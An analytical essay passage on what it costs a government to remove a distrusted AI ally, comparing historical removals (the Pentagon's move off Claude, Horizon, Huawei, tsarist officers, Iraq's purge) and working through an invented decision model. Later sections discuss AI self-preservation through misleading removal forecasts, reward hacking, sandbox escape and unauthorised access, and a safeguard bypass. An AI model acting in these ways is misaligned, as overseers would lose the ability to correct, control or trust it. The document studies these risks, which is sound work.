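American commanders could not wait for the new army, so from late summer they recruited their own local units, called the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps, to guard bases, clear rubbish and patrol. Ricardo Sanchez, who led the coalition's forces, later said that some of the early training was superb and some "absolutely abysmal". The transition gap therefore remained open even after thousands of Iraqis were back in uniform, because these hastily assembled units could not do the work of a trained force.

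### Trying to undo the purge

Civilian officials and army officers began making exceptions to the CPA's Order 1 almost immediately, allowing scores of senior party members to stay in jobs that nobody else could do. In June 2003 Bremer cancelled every exemption he had not personally approved. The next month his adviser Ryan Crocker warned him that officials were applying the order differently from place to place and that the procedure for exemptions was too slow. Crocker thought an Iraqi body would judge individual cases better.

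Bremer agreed, and in September the Governing Council, a group of Iraqi politicians he had appointed, set up a commission to run the purge. Its head was Ahmad Chalabi, who had spent years in exile campaigning against Saddam. His deputy, Nouri al-Maliki, later became prime minister. Within two weeks the commission cancelled all the exemptions for members of the fourth rank and extended the ban to the media and civic organisations. Bremer questioned the changes but accepted them in November. In December the Coalition Provisional Authority's memo *De-Ba'athification* (2003) told his staff to take no further part in the purge, which was now the Iraqis' responsibility.

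A week after signing that memo, Bremer asked an adviser whether he should suspend the purge, since American troops had just captured Saddam and Iraqis had less reason to fear his return. The adviser recommended against it, and by then Bremer would have had to overrule the commission. CPA officials came to believe that Chalabi was using the purge to advance his own career. Pierson's argument that people defend arrangements that give them authority applies here to the removal itself, because it gave the commission authority. Bremer could issue Order 1 quickly, but he could not easily withdraw it once the commission existed.

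In April 2004, with revolts under way in several cities, Bremer announced that thousands of dismissed teachers could return and that the new army needed experienced senior officers. The Governing Council objected to the teachers' return. That spring American marines also handed Fallujah to a brigade led by former officers of the old army. These officers had experience, but some of the brigade's members sided with the insurgents, and it collapsed by September.

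Iraq's parliament passed a new law in January 2008. It let many members of the fourth rank return to government work and gave pensions to many others, but it kept former senior members out of the most sensitive departments. The old commission continued under a new name, and in 2010 it barred about 500 candidates from the parliamentary election. ICTJ (2013) concluded that the purge was still causing serious instability seven years after it began.

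### Western Germany after 1945

The Iraqi exiles who first proposed the purge modelled it on the removal of Nazis from German public life. The German purge was much larger, affecting 2.5 per cent of the people in the American zone, according to Dobbins, whereas the CPA's planners aimed at roughly 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. At first, the Americans allowed the most senior Nazis to do only manual work. So many dismissals left schools, courts and town halls short of staff, but Germany did not fall into civil war.

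The number of people dismissed therefore cannot alone explain why the Iraqi purge went so badly. The Allies ran Germany directly and had about 1.6 million American soldiers there when the war ended, in addition to British, French and Soviet forces. They also dissolved the German army, but millions of its soldiers were unarmed prisoners, whom the Allies released over several years. In Iraq, about 150,000 coalition troops faced an army whose soldiers had gone home with their rifles.

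Many dismissed German officials got their jobs back. In 1946 the Americans and British began handing denazification to German tribunals, which put most of those they judged into the mildest categories. Article 131 of West Germany's 1949 constitution required parliament to settle the legal position of public employees who had lost their posts in 1945. The resulting 1951 law gave them a right to reinstatement or a pension, and required public employers to reserve about a fifth of their posts for them. It excluded most former members of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, and anyone a tribunal had placed in the two most serious categories. The law covered several hundred thousand people, but many were career soldiers or officials who had fled from the east, so the total overstates how many dismissed Nazis returned.

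West Germany gained people who knew how to run courts, tax offices and railways. A large group with reason to resent democracy also came to depend on it for their salaries. No one can say how much of the country's stability this explains, because the economy was growing fast and foreign troops remained there. But few of the returning officials worked openly against the new constitution.

Much of the harm from keeping Nazi-era officials in West Germany fell on the Nazis' victims. A survivor of persecution might have to ask for compensation from an official who had served the government responsible. *The Rosenburg Files* (2016), a study that Germany's Justice Ministry commissioned, found that 77 per cent of the ministry's senior officials in 1957 had belonged to the Nazi Party. One of them, Eduard Dreher, had sought death sentences for minor offences as a wartime prosecutor. He worked on a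 1968 law whose wording ended many prosecutions of accessories to Nazi murders, though historians still disagree about whether he intended this. Hans Globke, who had helped write an official commentary on the Nazis' race laws, ran the chancellor's office for ten years.

An Iraqi version of the 1951 law would have done similar harm. A Kurdish family might have seen the officer who destroyed their village back in uniform. The CPA tried to spare Iraqis this by dismissing people first and considering individual cases later. It then brought some of them back during a war, when they had more reason to refuse and less reason to be loyal. A cabinet that removes its experts all at once should expect either to lose some functions for years or to take some of the experts back. It would at least keep the second option open if, before signing the order, it drew up complete staff lists and arranged to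 keep paying people.

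## What the cases share, and how to calculate the victor's choice

In each of the five removals, an institution set out to get rid of something it distrusted while it still needed the work done.

| | Claude | Horizon | Huawei equipment | Tsarist officers | Baathists and Iraq's army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Sorting and analysing intelligence | Recording sales and keeping branch accounts | Carrying calls and data | Command, staff work and teaching | Running ministries, schools and defence |
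| Reason for removal | Anthropic might withhold or alter it | Old and faulty | Fear of Chinese interference | Fear of betrayal, then an invented plot | Fear of the party's return |
| Substitute at the start | None on classified networks | None ready | Rival equipment on sale | Fewer than 2,000 new commanders | None trained |
| Skill in-house | Most analysts had recently worked without it | Fujitsu held much of it | Carriers ran their networks but lacked crews | Grew as the academy trained successors | The orders dismissed much of it |
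| Planned time | Six months | Out of Fujitsu's data centres by March 2023 | US: about two years; UK: seven and a half | No date | Immediate |
| Actual time | Just over seven months | Still in use, with removal expected by 2030 | US: over four and a half years for the slowest; UK: not yet due | Seven to ten years after victory for staff work | Days, with some people invited back within a year |
| Known cost | Unpublished | £199 million in Fujitsu extensions, £492 million in new contracts | US: $4.98 billion approved; UK: up to £2 billion expected | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
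| Outcome | Other AI models took over | Two replacements failed | Service continued | The army kept working | Services and security suffered |

The Pentagon, the telephone carriers and the Bolsheviks mostly kept the old system or the old experts working until a replacement could do the job. This prolonged the danger but kept the work going. The Post Office also kept Horizon running, but abandoned two replacements before either was ready. In Iraq, the CPA dismissed people first and looked for successors afterwards.

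### Why some removals were harder than others

How deeply the system was integrated explains some of the differences. Civilian agencies whose staff reached Claude through a website cut it off within days, while Palantir needed months to take it out of Maven. According to Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large amounts of data, replacing the services that check users' identities and training staff on the new system.

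Huawei's radios count against this explanation. Rival equipment could do the same standard job, yet removing the radios took years because the masts were remote and crews and parts were scarce. Maven also counts against it, if Emil Michael was right that the work there had moved within about five months. Palantir's software stood between the analysts and the model, so the company could change the model without replacing the whole platform. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that rely on AI, recommends building such a layer.

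The lack of a substitute fits the Russian and Iraqi cases better. The Bolsheviks could replace their staff officers only as fast as the new academy trained others, and the CPA had nobody ready to replace the people it dismissed. But Ericsson and Nokia sold alternatives to Huawei's equipment from the beginning, and postal software was on the market while the Post Office was writing its own.

One could answer that a product on sale is a substitute only if the institution can adopt it. Tran asks whether an alternative is feasible technically, contractually and organisationally, and the Post Office in 2024 lacked the organisation to introduce one. This stricter definition fits more of the cases but makes the explanation harder to disprove, because one can explain any slow removal by saying that no substitute was feasible.

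Lack of will played a part. Some Pentagon staff delayed, hoping for a settlement, and Congress left rural carriers short of money for 33 months. Iraq is the strongest evidence against this explanation, since Paul Bremer did not lack will and the removal he ordered did the most damage. The Bolsheviks always distrusted the old officers but kept them because they needed them.

Apparent weakness of will may also be sensible caution. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit observed that firms often absorb losses for long periods before they close, and showed why this can be rational when prices are unpredictable and both closing and reopening cost money. Such a firm should close only once the price has fallen below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of closing. The effect was significant even when the one-off costs of closing and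 reopening were small.

The cases suggest that integration mainly affects how long a removal takes, while the lack of a substitute affects how badly the work suffers. The will to remove the system matters most when the removal turns out to be slow and somebody has to keep paying for it.

A cabinet cannot work out its odds of success from any of this. A generous count would make four of the five removals successes. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would still run from about 28% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because difficult and controversial removals leave more records than easy ones.

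### A rule for the decision

The victor can compare the expected harm of keeping the AI over a given period with the one-off cost of removing it plus the losses during the transition gap. Removal is worthwhile when

*pD* + *wT* > *C* + *gG*

The values below are invented, and amounts of money are in millions of crowns, an imaginary currency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Period the cabinet considers | 60 months |
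| *p* | Chance that the AI causes a disaster in that period | 10% |
| *D* | Damage from a disaster | 6,000 |
| *w* | Ordinary losses from keeping the AI, such as missing shipments | 2 a month |
| *C* | One-off cost of rebuilding, recertification and retraining | 200 |
| *G* | Length of the transition gap | 12 months |
| *g* | Losses during the gap | 20 a month |

Keeping the AI has an expected cost of 0.1 × 6,000 + 2 × 60, or 720. Removing it costs 200 + 20 × 12, or 440, so the cabinet should remove it. This assumes that the AI stops on the first day of the gap and that the people who take over do no comparable harm. Both totals also have to include deaths and lost territory, and ministers may disagree about how to weigh those against money.

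The cases provide some figures for *C* and *G* but none for *p*, the chance of a disaster. The cabinet can partly get around this by calculating the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal, which is (440 − 120)/6,000, or about 5%. Ministers who put the risk at 10% or at 30% should then make the same choice, since both estimates are above 5%.

The cabinet can also reduce the expected harm without removing anything, as the Post Office did when it stopped prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures. The harm can be large. The British government has so far funded about £1.5 billion in payments to Horizon's victims, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. That is more than the £1.1 billion budget for New Branch IT.

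### Three changes to the example

A substitute, a shortage of skilled staff or a second enemy can each change the result, even if the AI is just as trustworthy as before.

| Situation | Expected harm of keeping | One-off cost | Losses in the gap | Added risk of attack | Total cost of removal | Better choice over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 720 | 200 | 240 | 0 | 440 | Remove |
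| Substitute already running in parallel | 720 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | Remove |
| No skilled staff remain | 720 | 400 | 720 | 0 | 1,120 | Keep for now |
| A rival could attack during the gap | 720 | 200 | 240 | 400 | 840 | Keep for now |

If a substitute is already running in parallel, the government has paid for most of the work and loses only one month's output. Removal costs 60, half of the AI's ordinary losses over five years, so the cabinet should remove the AI even if it thinks a disaster is impossible. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin was in roughly this position in March 2026. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quoted it as expecting "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single AI supplier, though the company had an interest in sounding prepared.

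Running an old system alongside its replacement also costs money. Britain is paying £9.5 million to maintain the 1974 Police National Computer for one year while the new system already handles many queries, according to Clubic.

With no skilled staff, the example assumes that the gap lasts three years and the one-off cost doubles. Over five years, removal then costs more than it saves. Over ten years, with the same risk in each half, the chance of a disaster rises to 19% and the expected harm of keeping the AI rises to 1,380, so removal becomes the better choice. Politicians who look only a few years ahead, as Paul Pierson described, would keep the AI. A cabinet may not realise that it lacks skilled staff. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has let the manual process lapse, regardless of its official plans, and recommends regular exercises to check.

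If a rival might attack while supply planning is weak, the cost of removal also includes *qB*, where *q* is the added chance of an attack and *B* is the damage it would do. With *q* at 8% and *B* at 5,000, this adds 400 and brings the total to 840, which makes removal too expensive for now. A peace treaty that cut *q* to 2% would lower the total to 540, and the cabinet could go ahead. A parallel substitute would lower it further, because it would shorten the gap to one month and give the rival a twelfth of the time to attack. Removal would then cost about 93, a saving almost twice as large as for a government with no enemies.

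### What "cannot afford" can mean

Ministers who say they cannot afford to remove a system may simply lack the money. The smaller American carriers knew what to buy and from whom, but for almost three years they could not pay for all of it. Borrowing solved that problem, but they still had to find crews and permits.

Removal may instead be too dangerous for now. In March 2026, during the war against Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use there (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). A tested substitute would have made it safe to switch Claude off that week, and an end to the fighting might have, but a larger budget would not.

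For some functions, replacement is impossible for some years at any price. In early 1919, the government could not have trained enough commanders by the summer to fill the Red Army's shortage, however much it spent. In the rule, *G* stays long however much the government adds to *C*.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such a delay might last. In its model, a long period of heavy AI use can push people's ability to adapt below a threshold, after which it keeps falling even if they stop using the AI. Recovery requires either direct investment in their abilities or a change in conditions that lowers the threshold, so an order to stop using the AI would not be enough. A government in this position can still abandon the function, but it has to decide whether it could survive without the work.

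A government that misjudges which problem it has will choose the wrong remedy. More money would have done little for the Post Office in 2024, and waiting for peace does not help a government that is only short of money.

### When waiting lowers the cost

In the original example, each year that the AI stays has an expected cost of 144, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost of removal by more than that. Suppose the government spends the year training planners and building new software while the AI keeps running, which shortens the gap from twelve months to one. This saves 220, for a net gain of 76 before subtracting the cost of running both systems.

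The Bolsheviks gained from waiting because they were training successors and their army was shrinking. BT gained because it could replace much of its Huawei equipment when it would have been buying new equipment anyway.

Waiting can also provide information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that when a firm cannot undo a decision, a simple comparison of benefits and costs leaves out the value of keeping the choice open. Removing an AI is also partly irreversible, because a government that disconnects it must pay to restore the connections.

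Suppose the 10% risk in the example comes from a one-in-five chance that the AI is hostile, and a hostile AI has an even chance of causing a disaster within five years. An audit would take six months. If it is reliable, the cabinet can keep the AI during the audit and then remove it only if it proves hostile. The expected loss is then about 246, compared with 440 for immediate removal. But if the audit misses half of all hostile systems, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 483, and immediate removal is better.

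### When waiting raises the cost

If nobody is training successors, delay usually makes removal harder. Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost that people face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it. An institution usually budgets for equipment and training when it adopts a system, but it may not notice the loss of skill until it tries to remove the system.

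In Lambiotte's model, most of this loss happens early, so a third year with the AI would add little to the loss for planners who used it throughout the first two. But the number of people who have ever done the work keeps falling as they retire or leave.

A well-behaved AI may make this worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm that spends less on preserving its workers' skills as its AI becomes more reliable, because the workers will seldom need to step in. The firm does not cut this spending if the AI becomes more capable but no more reliable. A government would therefore be most tempted to close its training school after several quiet years, when an AI ally that was waiting for a better moment to act against it would look the same as a loyal one.

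An institution can also become more dependent on AI in general while it is removing a particular system. In September 2026, as the Pentagon was finishing its move away from Claude, one official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through an AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official wanted them to learn a new skill. If many managers did the same, the department would find it easier to change suppliers but harder to work without AI.

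### Removing one function at a time

The cabinet can decide separately about each of the AI ally's three jobs, so the table divides the invented totals from the original example among them.

| Function | Expected harm of keeping | Cost of removal | Net gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | 350 | 60 | 290 |
| Planning supplies | 320 | 240 | 80 |
| Running the payroll | 50 | 140 | −90 |
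| All three | 720 | 440 | 280 |

In this example, intelligence is the first job to take from the AI. An AI that chooses which messages the analysts read could hide a great deal from them, and after an armistice the government can abandon most of the sorting with little loss. The payroll is the last, because auditors can check each payment against fixed rules and a month of errors would hurt thousands of families. Removing the AI from intelligence and supply but keeping it on the payroll gives a net gain of 370, compared with 280 for removing it from everything. If the cabinet has no skilled planners left and cannot yet take back supply, it can still stop using the AI for intelligence.

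The Bolsheviks followed a similar order, replacing most of the old officers in field command several years before those in staff work. The Post Office now plans to end its dependence on Fujitsu before it removes Horizon.

However, each stage has to remove a danger completely, and replacing only some of a carrier's masts does not do that. Sorting the safe uses from the dangerous ones also takes time.

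The figures also rest on the assumption that an AI confined to the payroll could not reach the other systems. If keeping it there gave it a way back into the supply network, and this added more than 90 to the expected harm, the cabinet should remove it from the payroll as well.

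## How removing an AI ally would differ from the earlier cases

The systems and people in the earlier cases had limited jobs. Claude sorted intelligence reports, Horizon kept accounts, and the tsarist officers did work that younger men could learn. An AI ally capable enough to decide a war might do work that no person has ever done, write software for the rest of the government and advise ministers on its own future. In other ways it would be easier to remove. For example, a government that has kept a copy of an AI can restore it to an earlier state, which is impossible with an army officer.

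### Work that nobody has done by hand

The studies of doctors and pilots concerned people who had once done the work themselves. Suppose that before the war the supply ministry drew up a weekly convoy schedule for each region, and that the AI now replans every lorry's route each hour using fuel levels, weather and the state of the bridges. Former planners can relearn how to draw up the weekly schedule, but no person has ever done the hourly replanning.

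The ministry could still go back to weekly schedules if it kept larger stocks in its depots to allow for late lorries. In the victor's calculation, some output would then be lost even after the transition gap ends. If weekly planning costs 4 million crowns a month more than the AI's planning, the last 48 months of the five-year period add 192 million to the cost of removal, raising it from 440 million to 632 million. That is below the 720 million that keeping the AI is expected to cost, but removal would no longer be worthwhile if the difference were 6 million a month.

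The ministry may also have lost the managers who coordinated the old work. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that gives each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. In this model, AI can replace staff abruptly and leaves fewer layers of management, with each manager supervising more people. These results depend on the assumption that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of a person rises with skill, which Banerjee and Singh call a premise, not a universal fact. They study only adoption, but a ministry that had followed this path would have to rebuild its chain of command as well as retrain its planners, which would raise the one-off cost of removal and lengthen the gap.

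### Many functions that could fail together

The ally in the scenario has three jobs, but a more capable one might have thirty. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off one component may leave the wider process running, because other systems and people have already acted on its output. Spare copies of an AI can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but the government then has more copies to find and stop.

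Removing an AI from many functions at once can do more harm than the separate removals combined. Soldiers can put up with a late payday if the food arrives, and a supply office can cope with bad schedules if its staff are being paid. The monthly loss during the gap therefore grows faster than the number of functions. But the damage from a disaster grows too, because one fault could now affect everything the AI runs. A wider role increases the potential harm from both keeping and removing the AI, so it does not by itself settle which is better.

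Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how such dependence could itself become dangerous. He supposed that training might produce systems that seek influence, because being useful is a good way to gain it. These systems would cooperate as long as people could manage without them. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano thought they would probably stop during a period of strain, such as a war. His scenario assumes that training can readily produce such systems and that people cannot reliably detect them. He does not estimate how likely either assumption is to hold.

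If Christiano is right, the chance of a disaster depends partly on how long the transition gap would be, but the cabinet's rule treats the two as independent. In the earlier example, a government with no skilled staff kept its AI because removal would have cost 1,120 million crowns. If the lack of staff also raised the chance of a disaster from 10% to 17%, keeping the AI would cost 1,140 million crowns, and removal would be slightly cheaper. The governments that find removal hardest may therefore also have the greatest need to attempt it.

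### Software that stays behind

A government can disconnect an AI and still depend on programs the AI wrote. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, distinguishes dependence on a finished system from dependence on the means of producing software, which she calls "software production lock-in". An organisation is locked in this way when it has fitted its tests, records, working methods and staff skills to one company's AI. It then needs that AI, or a costly substitute, to change any of its other software. Her argument is conceptual and concerns Europe's ability to choose its own technology. She recommends using open interfaces and keeping the skills to check software independently.

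Software projects often seem to leave flawed AI-written code unrepaired for a long time. Schieferdecker cites a study of 304,362 AI-generated changes to public software projects, which found that those changes had introduced 484,606 problems. Most were untidy design, which makes code harder to maintain but doesn't break it, and the study gives no sign of sabotage. About 24% of the problems were still there in the latest version examined.

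Removing the AI removes only part of the danger if the software it wrote stays in use. Suppose the ministry disconnects its ally but keeps the payroll and supply programs it wrote, and these leave a 3% chance of the same disaster. That adds 180 million crowns to the expected cost of removal, bringing it to 620 million. Rewriting all the programs might add 300 million instead, for a total of 740 million, which is more than the expected cost of keeping the AI. The ministry should then rewrite the few programs that could do the most damage and accept some risk from the rest.

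It may also misjudge how well it could do this. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI output can hide a loss of human ability, because managers see the work being finished and assume the organisation still understands it. He combines evidence from several fields but does not measure the loss directly. In one trial he cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Newer tools may well save time, but the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge how a tool affects their work.

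### Advice about its own removal

Ministers deciding whether to remove the AI would need to know how long the gap would last and what a replacement would cost. The AI holds most of the records, so their officials would probably ask it. Suppose it forecasts a gap of 24 months when the true figure is 12. Removal would then appear to cost 680 million crowns, and the chance of disaster needed to justify removal would rise from about 5% to about 9%. A hostile system could protect itself by overstating the gap, without making any false statement about its own aims.

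Even a system with no wish to survive might give ministers misleading advice. The first half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that get very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crimes or customer complaints, while the things people care about get worse. A supply system that officials judge by complaints from garrisons might learn to produce reassuring reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a small case of this from February 2026. A model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

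*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a slower loss of control that needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. They argue that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to listen to people. Changes in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce each other, so people lose the influence they would need to reverse course. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in most of these roles and on competition pushing institutions to use it.

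For the victor, this mainly affects whose losses the cabinet counts. Missing shipments may hurt villages that have no say in the decision, while the contractors who profit from the AI have access to ministers. The scenario is still far from the condition Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the government has 800,000 human soldiers who would notice if their pay or food stopped. The Huawei removals also show that governments can bear large costs to remove something useful, although those governments did not have to rely on Huawei for their estimates.

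A cabinet can protect itself by having people who do not use the AI prepare separate estimates and by testing a short shutdown in one region. A month of real results would be harder to distort than a forecast. However, a hostile system might behave unusually badly during the test to make removal look dangerous.

### How much AI developers rely on their own models

The companies that make AI models are among their heaviest users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

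OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

These figures measure how much of the work the models do, not how badly the companies would cope without them. As Rohde notes of earlier figures from Anthropic, people still choose the tasks, review the code and fit it into larger systems. Without the models, Anthropic's engineers might write the same software more slowly or write less of it. Only an interruption in access to the models would show how much slower the work became.

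### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. They mostly stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks in practice environments.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
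| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

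Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's first pause. To restart the rest, the company first restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately, moving safety research to the new systems first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

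The second pause began in September and went further, because it also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying that training and internal use had both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had by then barred its models from reaching the internet during training. Staff could presumably still use older models during the pause. OpenAI has not published how much work they got done in those 11 days, although this would be some of the best evidence on how much removal disrupts an institution's work.

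OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research but gave no figure. It did estimate that monitoring models more closely takes about a fifth as much computing power as running them, though the amount varies widely between tasks. In the victor's calculation, such monitoring adds to the ordinary monthly cost of keeping an AI and, if it works, lowers the chance of a disaster. The added expense would probably be small compared with the harm of losing an army's supply planning for a year.

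Some of the disruption at Anthropic came earlier. In April it stopped all changes to its main practice environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system behind them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments and had to recertify each one they repaired. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. All this was done to make models safer to keep, and removing them would have required different work.

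The pauses mainly affected work on building and testing new models, while customers kept using the existing ones. A government that did the same would refuse its ally's next upgrade and leave the current version planning convoys. This could limit the danger from a fault in future versions, but it would do little about a fault in the current one. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If that happens, a company that wants to stop one AI may need another to do it safely.

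### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government caused a faster removal in June 2026. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, the company cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

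The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which the commerce secretary confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Users got Fable 5 back the next day. A group of American organisations had regained Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to those or to another company's.

A supplier can therefore disconnect a model from all its users almost at once. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, and few customers can have reorganised their work around it by then. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a figure for lost work. The suspension is much better evidence of how quickly a government can have a model switched off than of how much losing one would disrupt work after two years of use.

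Removing an AI system may also do little to reduce the danger that prompted the removal. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. In one case the model wrote code to exploit a weakness. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same code, including several older and smaller ones. Anthropic chose the tests and wanted its product back, so its finding needs independent confirmation. If it is right, suspending Fable 5 barely reduced this particular danger, because anyone could have produced the code with a model still on sale.

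Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A government could restrict its AI ally in a similar way, sending the riskiest decisions to a weaker system or to people. This would make the service slightly worse all the time but make a disaster less likely.

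### Replacing the ally with another AI

The strongest reason to expect an easy removal is that other models can take over, as they did at the Pentagon. Rohde suggests that an organisation may find it harder to change the model it relies on than its cloud provider, because staff have built so much around that model. The Pentagon's experience counts against this, but a small country might not have several companies competing for its work.

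Replacing an AI system helps little if the substitute has the same fault. By August 2026, Anthropic and Meta had both reported behaviour similar to that of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests. Only two involved OpenAI's models, so models may differ in how often they misbehave, but the count means little unless we know how often the institute tested each one.

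An experiment at Anthropic suggests why the problem is widespread. Its researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before that training and several released models misbehaved less. Companies that train models in many hastily built environments could therefore produce similar faults independently. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

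Testing before adoption may not catch the fault either. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour in advance.

A government could also restore an earlier version of its ally. When Anthropic noticed the notes to "the reviewer" in February, it discarded three days of training and restarted from a copy saved before the habit appeared. It lost little work because staff spotted the problem within days. A cabinet that finds unexplained shipments after two years may not know when the fault began, and a version from the first month of the war would have no information about depots opened since.

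The table compares these choices over five years, using the earlier example. It assumes that moving to a rival AI costs 140 million crowns, including the cost of a two-month gap, and that restoring an earlier version costs 60 million, including the cost of a one-month gap.

| What takes over | Cost of the change | Expected harm afterwards | Total, in millions of crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 440 | 0 | 440 |
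| Rival AI with a 3% chance of causing a disaster | 140 | 180 | 320 |
| Rival AI with the same fault | 140 | 720 | 860 |
| Earlier version without the fault | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Earlier version that already had the fault | 60 | 720 | 780 |

Keeping the ally costs 720 million, so switching to a system with the same fault is worse than doing nothing, even if the switch is cheap. The rival AI is a better choice than human staff only if its chance of causing a disaster is below 5%. Under the rule, substitutes lower the one-off cost and shorten the gap, but the cabinet must add any danger they bring.

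### Having the AI train its successors

An AI ally could write down how it does its work, answer planners' questions and set them exercises based on past convoys. It could also teach a thousand students at once, which no retiring tsarist officer could have done. In the Turkish school experiment, students who could just ask for answers learned less, which suggests that the design of the lessons matters. Good teaching would shorten the gap and reduce the cost of retraining.

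However, the government distrusts the AI that wrote the manual. The AI might leave out the reason for the extra winter fuel to hide something, or because it could not describe its own methods accurately. Even a full written account of its reasoning might not be reliable. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally used models' written reasoning in some of their training, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide what they are really doing.

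People can check a manual without trusting its author. The ministry could give former planners the records from a hundred past weeks and ask them to plan each week's convoys from the manual alone. Someone would then have to find out why any of their plans differed from the AI's. This test would expose missing rules for ordinary weeks but might not expose missing instructions that mattered only in rare emergencies. If the manual shortened the gap from twelve months to eight, it would save 80 million crowns, so checking it would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

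An AI that knows it is training its replacement is in the same position as the specialists whom Vatsetis compared to squeezed lemons. A hostile AI would have a reason to act before it finished the training. The government should therefore restrict the AI's access to the most dangerous functions before asking it for the manual, although the restrictions might reveal the government's plans.

### Whether victory lowers the pressure

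Once the enemy is beaten, the risk of attack during the gap is lower, and slower convoys may be good enough, which would reduce the monthly loss. There was no similar opportunity to remove Huawei's equipment or Horizon, because people need telephones and post offices just as much after a war.

However, the monthly loss from removing the AI might go up after a victory. If the government occupies the defeated country, it has to feed more people, guard more roads and read messages in places where its soldiers are unpopular. An occupation can require more than its planners expected, as the Americans found in Iraq.

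A third power could also keep the pressure high. Competition has already weakened one promise to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if it could not control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work while their competitors continued, so rivalry does not rule out stopping for a few weeks. Neither company gave up its models, and a government facing a hostile neighbour might likewise accept a short test shutdown but refuse to go a year without the system.

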